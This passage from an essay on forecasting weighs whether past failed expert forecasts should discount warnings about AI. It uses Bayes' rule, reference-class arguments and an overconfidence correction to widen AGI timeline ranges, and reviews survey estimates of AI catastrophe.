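The successful warnings above were chosen just as selectively as a sceptic's list of failures. Neither set includes disasters that most experts missed, such as China's famine of 1959 to 1961. Choosing the forecasts before looking at the outcomes, for example by taking everything one body published, avoids this problem. The UN's population projections, the RAND panels and the oil price polls are records of this kind, but they contain very few forecasts of catastrophe.

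### How much a warning should move a reader

Bayes' rule shows how much a warning is worth. Let p be the probability of disaster before any warning, a the chance that experts warn when a disaster is coming, and b the chance that they warn when none is. The probability after a warning is

p × a ÷ (p × a + (1 − p) × b)

If 50 of 1,000 possible new dangers would lead to disaster, and experts warn about 90% of those 50 and 80% of the 950 harmless ones, they will give 45 correct warnings and 760 false ones. Only 5.6% of the warnings are correct, so a warning barely raises the probability of disaster above the original 5%.

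The table keeps a at 90% and varies the other two numbers.

| Chance of a warning when no disaster is coming | Starting at 1% | Starting at 5% | Starting at 20% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 1% | 5% | 20% |
| 80% | 1.1% | 5.6% | 22% |
| 50% | 1.8% | 8.7% | 31% |
| 10% | 8.3% | 32% | 69% |

In the top row, experts warn equally often whether or not a disaster is coming, so their warning should neither raise nor lower the reader's estimate of its probability. A warning should lower that estimate only if experts warn less often when a disaster is coming, which none of the sceptics claims. A long history of false alarms can therefore justify ignoring AI experts, but that leaves the reader with their starting probability, which has to come from arguments about AI.

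The old record gives no information about that starting probability. We could in principle calculate b from it, but that would require a full count of harmless cases, including those in which experts saw no reason to warn, and nobody keeps one. Suppose there were 20 harmless cases, with warnings in eight. Then b is 40%, and a warning raises a 5% starting probability to 10.6%. Two more famous failures would raise b to ten in 22 and lower the result to 9.4%. If four of the original eight predicted disasters would have happened without action, b would fall to four in 16 and the result would rise to about 16%. In this example, sorting the averted disasters correctly changes the result more than collecting further failures.

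What counts as a warning also matters. Most food specialists who published detailed projections in the 1960s disagreed with Ehrlich, so counting only warnings shared by most of a field's specialists would leave him out. AI warnings would pass that stricter test. *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot* (Alexander, 2026) reports that the 2024 round of ESPAI had 1,580 respondents, and that over half gave at least a 10% chance that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power. But specialists can agree and still be wrong, as the whole 1983 oil panel was, in the same direction.

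### Is there a past case like AI?

In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, the Princeton computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor (2024) argue that no reference class exists for human extinction by AI. An insurer can estimate a driver's risk from the accidents of similar drivers, and choosing a different group of drivers might change the estimate by 20%. A reference class is harder to choose for political events. Someone forecasting in 2015 whether Greece would leave the euro could have compared it with failed negotiations, withdrawals from treaties or forced changes of currency.

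People have suggested basing AI forecasts on the extinction of animal species, the industrial revolution or accidents that killed many people. Narayanan and Kapoor think none of these helps with the main uncertainties, which are whether anyone will build superintelligent AI and whether people would lose control of it.

Forecasters can sometimes use theory in place of past cases. No large asteroid has struck in recorded history, but astronomers have observed thousands of small impacts, know how their frequency falls with size, and can calculate what size of impact would ruin harvests worldwide. Nobody has an equivalent theory of AI. Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that the published probabilities are "feelings dressed up as numbers" and should not decide policy.

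Narayanan and Kapoor's argument also undermines the popular argument from failed forecasts. If no past event is similar enough to AI to give a probability of disaster, the famine forecasts of 1968 are not similar enough to rule one out. They do not draw that conclusion. They place the burden of proof on people who want to restrict AI, and deliberately leave aside the reasons why forecasts might be too low. They also claim that restricting AI development would probably increase the risk of extinction. A reader pointed out beneath the essay that this prediction has no reference class either. A government that sets every estimate aside still has to choose a policy, and doing nothing makes sense only if the risk is small.

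The famine comparison has another weakness. In *The Doom Franchise* (2026), the Berkeley computer scientist Ben Recht puts Ehrlich's book, the World3 model and the AI forecasts in one tradition, in which exponential curves lend scientific authority to old fears. But he argues that scenarios such as *AI 2027* collect what engineers and executives already say they want to build: "They are design documents, not forecasts."

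If Recht is right, adaptation works differently for AI. In the 1960s governments, foundations and farmers were spending money to prevent the famine that Ehrlich forecast, whereas AI companies are spending enormous sums to make the forecasts of AI's abilities come true. The failed famine forecasts are therefore a poor precedent for forecasts of when AI will match people. They are a better precedent for forecasts of an AI catastrophe, because almost everyone would try to prevent one.

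### Widening the range

The old forecasts erred in both directions, so they give no reason to move an AI date earlier or later. They do show that forecasters' ranges were too narrow. Shlyakhter, Kammen and colleagues (1994), in *Quantifying the credibility of energy projections from trends in past data*, checked past forecasts for more than 170 parts of the American energy economy. Extreme misses were much more common than a normal distribution, the usual bell curve, allows. Shlyakhter and Kammen (1993), in *Uncertainties in Modeling Low Probability/High Consequence Events*, describe how to correct for this:

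1. Take an old forecast with a low, a middle and a high value, and assume the forecaster saw a 68% chance of an outcome between the low and the high. On a bell curve, the distance from the middle to either end is then one standard deviation.
2. Divide the actual error by that standard deviation to get x, the size of the miss.
3. Repeat this for many forecasts. On a bell curve, only about 5% of misses exceed two standard deviations.
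4. Assume that forecasters underestimate their own uncertainty by varying amounts. Each true standard deviation is the stated one multiplied by 1 + u × |z|, where z is a random draw from a standard bell curve. If u is zero, the stated ranges were right, and a larger u means more overconfidence.
5. Find the u that fits the old record, and widen new ranges to match.

The parameter u, which measures how far stated uncertainties understate the real error, was about 1 for measurements of physical constants. It was about 3 for American energy forecasts and for the UN's 1972 projections of national populations in 1985. When u is 3, about 15% of outcomes land five or more stated standard deviations from the forecast, compared with fewer than one in a million on a bell curve. To have a 95% chance of containing the outcome, a range needs to be 1.9 times as wide as the bell curve implies when u is 1,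 and 4.1 times as wide when u is 3.

Shlyakhter and Kammen tried the method on France. The UN had projected a 2005 population of between about 58.0 and 59.7 million, with a middle figure of 58.9 million. They widened the range by a factor of 4.1, to between 55.2 and 62.1 million. The actual population of mainland France and Corsica was about 61 million, which was outside the UN's range but inside the wider one.

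The same method can be applied to LEAP, as an illustration. The panel's quartiles for AGI were 2039 and 2065, around a median of 2050, so the factors for 95% ranges do not fit. Under the method's assumptions, the size of a miss in stated standard deviations is

|z₁| × (1 + u × |z₂|)

where z₁ and z₂ are independent draws from a standard bell curve. Half of all misses are smaller than 0.67 when u is 0, 1.12 when u is 1, and 1.87 when u is 3. Dividing the last two numbers by the first gives factors of about 1.7 and 2.8.

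The simplest way to apply the factors is to multiply each quartile's distance from 2050 in calendar years. A factor of 2.8 moves the lower quartile from 11 years before 2050 to 31 years before it, and the upper quartile from 15 years after to 42 years after. The lower quartile would then be 2019, which is impossible because AGI had not arrived when the panel answered.

Using the ratio of waiting times avoids that. The lower quartile, median and upper quartile are 13, 24 and 39 years after 2026. The median wait is 24 ÷ 13, or about 1.85, times the lower-quartile wait. Raising 1.85 to the power 2.8 gives about 5.6, and 24 ÷ 5.6 is a little over four years, which moves the lower quartile to 2030. The same steps move the upper quartile to 2119.

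| Assumed overconfidence | Factor | Quartiles in calendar years | Quartiles by ratio of waiting times |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (u = 0) | 1 | 2039 and 2065 | 2039 and 2065 |
| As in physical constants (u = 1) | 1.7 | 2031 and 2076 | 2034 and 2081 |
| As in population and energy (u = 3) | 2.8 | 2019 and 2092 | 2030 and 2119 |

The 2119 figure is also impossible, because the panel's dates assume that AGI comes before 2100. Given so much overconfidence, it is more sensible to treat the panel's 20% chance of no AGI this century as too precise.

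The right factor for AI is a matter of judgement. A factor of 2.8 may be too large, because the UN's high and low figures carried no stated probability, while LEAP's quartiles do. The UN's world ranges also met the 68% standard, containing the actual population in 70% of cases, according to the National Research Council. However, national errors partly cancel in a world total, whereas the arrival of AGI is a single event with no such cancellation. Shlyakhter and Kammen also left out 31 of the 164 countries, mostly the worst misses, so their u of 3 understates how badly national projections can fail.

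LEAP will eventually provide a better figure from its own record, once enough of its short-range questions have answers.

The median stays at 2050 in every row of the table, but the date by which AGI has a one in four chance of arriving moves to the early 2030s or sooner. A reader who takes the old failures as evidence of overconfidence should therefore give more probability to AGI arriving within a few years, and also to its arriving very late or never.

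### Forecasts of AI catastrophe

Evidence about when AI will match people does not apply to whether it will cause a disaster. Dozens of forecasts that gave dates for AI's abilities have been tested against what happened, but no forecast of extinction has been, and a correct one never could be because nobody would be left to check it.

| Group | Question | Estimate |
|---|---|---|
| XPT AI specialists, 2022 | AI causes human extinction by 2100 | Median 3%, middle half 0.25% to 12% |
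| XPT superforecasters, 2022 | The same | Median 0.38%, three quarters at or below 1% |
| ESPAI respondents, 2024 | AI causes extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power | More than half gave at least 10% |
| LEAP experts, 2026, if AI progress is slow until 2030 | AI-related catastrophe by 2100 that kills over 10% of people within five years | Median 2% |
| LEAP experts, 2026, if AI progress is rapid until 2030 | The same | Median 10% |

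Some individuals go further. *Why don't people take the AI prophets of doom more seriously?* (Wennerberg, 2026) quotes Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment research at Anthropic, as putting the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade above 10%. According to *Will We All Go Together When We Go?* (Pinker, 2026), the blogger Scott Alexander, who helped write *AI 2027*, has given odds of between one in five and one in three. Pinker, a psychologist, is sceptical of such scenarios. In *An Open Letter to Scott Alexander* (2026), he accepts that the dangers of AI are real but argues that talk of doom may be counterproductive.

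The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* reports that the LEAP panel put the chance of catastrophe by 2100 at 10% if AI progress is rapid and 2% if it is slow. With a one in four chance of rapid progress and slow progress otherwise, these estimates imply a 4% chance of catastrophe (0.25 × 10% + 0.75 × 2%). Raising rapid progress to an even chance brings it to 6%. The calculation is rough because it combines medians and ignores anything between slow and rapid. It suggests that the panel's habit of underestimating AI's abilities is a reason to raise its catastrophe estimate, but only by a couple of percentage points. Most of the disagreement is about what happens after powerful AI exists, and the record of missed benchmarks is weak evidence about that.

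The XPT's organisers hoped that short-range accuracy would show whose long-range estimates to trust. Once the answers to 38 questions were known, the Forecasting Research Institute sorted participants into four groups by accuracy and compared their views on risks up to 2100. The correlations between accuracy and concern about these risks were all close to zero, and none was statistically significant.

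In 2024, Narayanan and Kapoor advised anyone who used the estimates at all to prefer the superforecasters', because domain experts usually forecast worse. The two groups have since been about equally accurate overall, and the domain experts did better on the AI questions. This removes much of the reason to prefer the superforecasters, but it does not justify preferring the domain experts on extinction.

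Even a far longer record might not show whether a forecaster overestimates very small risks. Narayanan and Kapoor imagine two forecasters who both know the true probability of every event, except that one never goes below 1%. That forecaster would put a one-in-a-million risk at 1%, which is ten thousand times too high. The mistake barely affects the forecaster's score, because the event hardly ever happens and 1% is close to zero. Narayanan and Kapoor calculate that telling the two apart would take about a hundred million forecasts with the logarithmic scoring rule, which penalises confident errors heavily, and about a trillion with the Brier score. Underestimates can be penalised far more, since a forecaster who gives zero probability to an event that then happens gets an infinite penalty under the logarithmic rule.

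The way a question is asked may matter even more than the choice of forecasters. In a survey of the public that accompanied the XPT, people who answered in odds, such as "1 in 1,000", put the risk of extinction about a million times lower than people who answered in percentages, according to a comment under the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"*. A staff member replied that specialists and superforecasters were probably less affected by the format, because they had thought about the subject or were used to small probabilities, but the institute had not tested this at the time.

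Belonging to the same community may also have raised the experts' estimates. About 42% of the XPT's experts had attended a meeting of the effective altruism movement, which has long treated AI as a leading danger, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. The movement could attract people who are already worried, or it could persuade people to worry. Few people on either side changed their minds during four months of debate in which participants were paid for persuading others.

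Forecasts of smaller disasters can be tested sooner. In 2026 LEAP asked about an AI-driven event that kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion of damage. The median expert gave it a 62% chance by 2050, the median superforecaster 70%, and the public 35%. Experts and superforecasters both thought that, if it happens, it has a one in four chance of coming by 2031 and an even chance by 2035. For the experts, that implies about a 16% chance by 2031 and 31% by 2035. Superforecasters rate extinction as much less likely than experts do but harm on this scale as slightly more likely, so the two groups disagree mainly about how bad a disaster could get.
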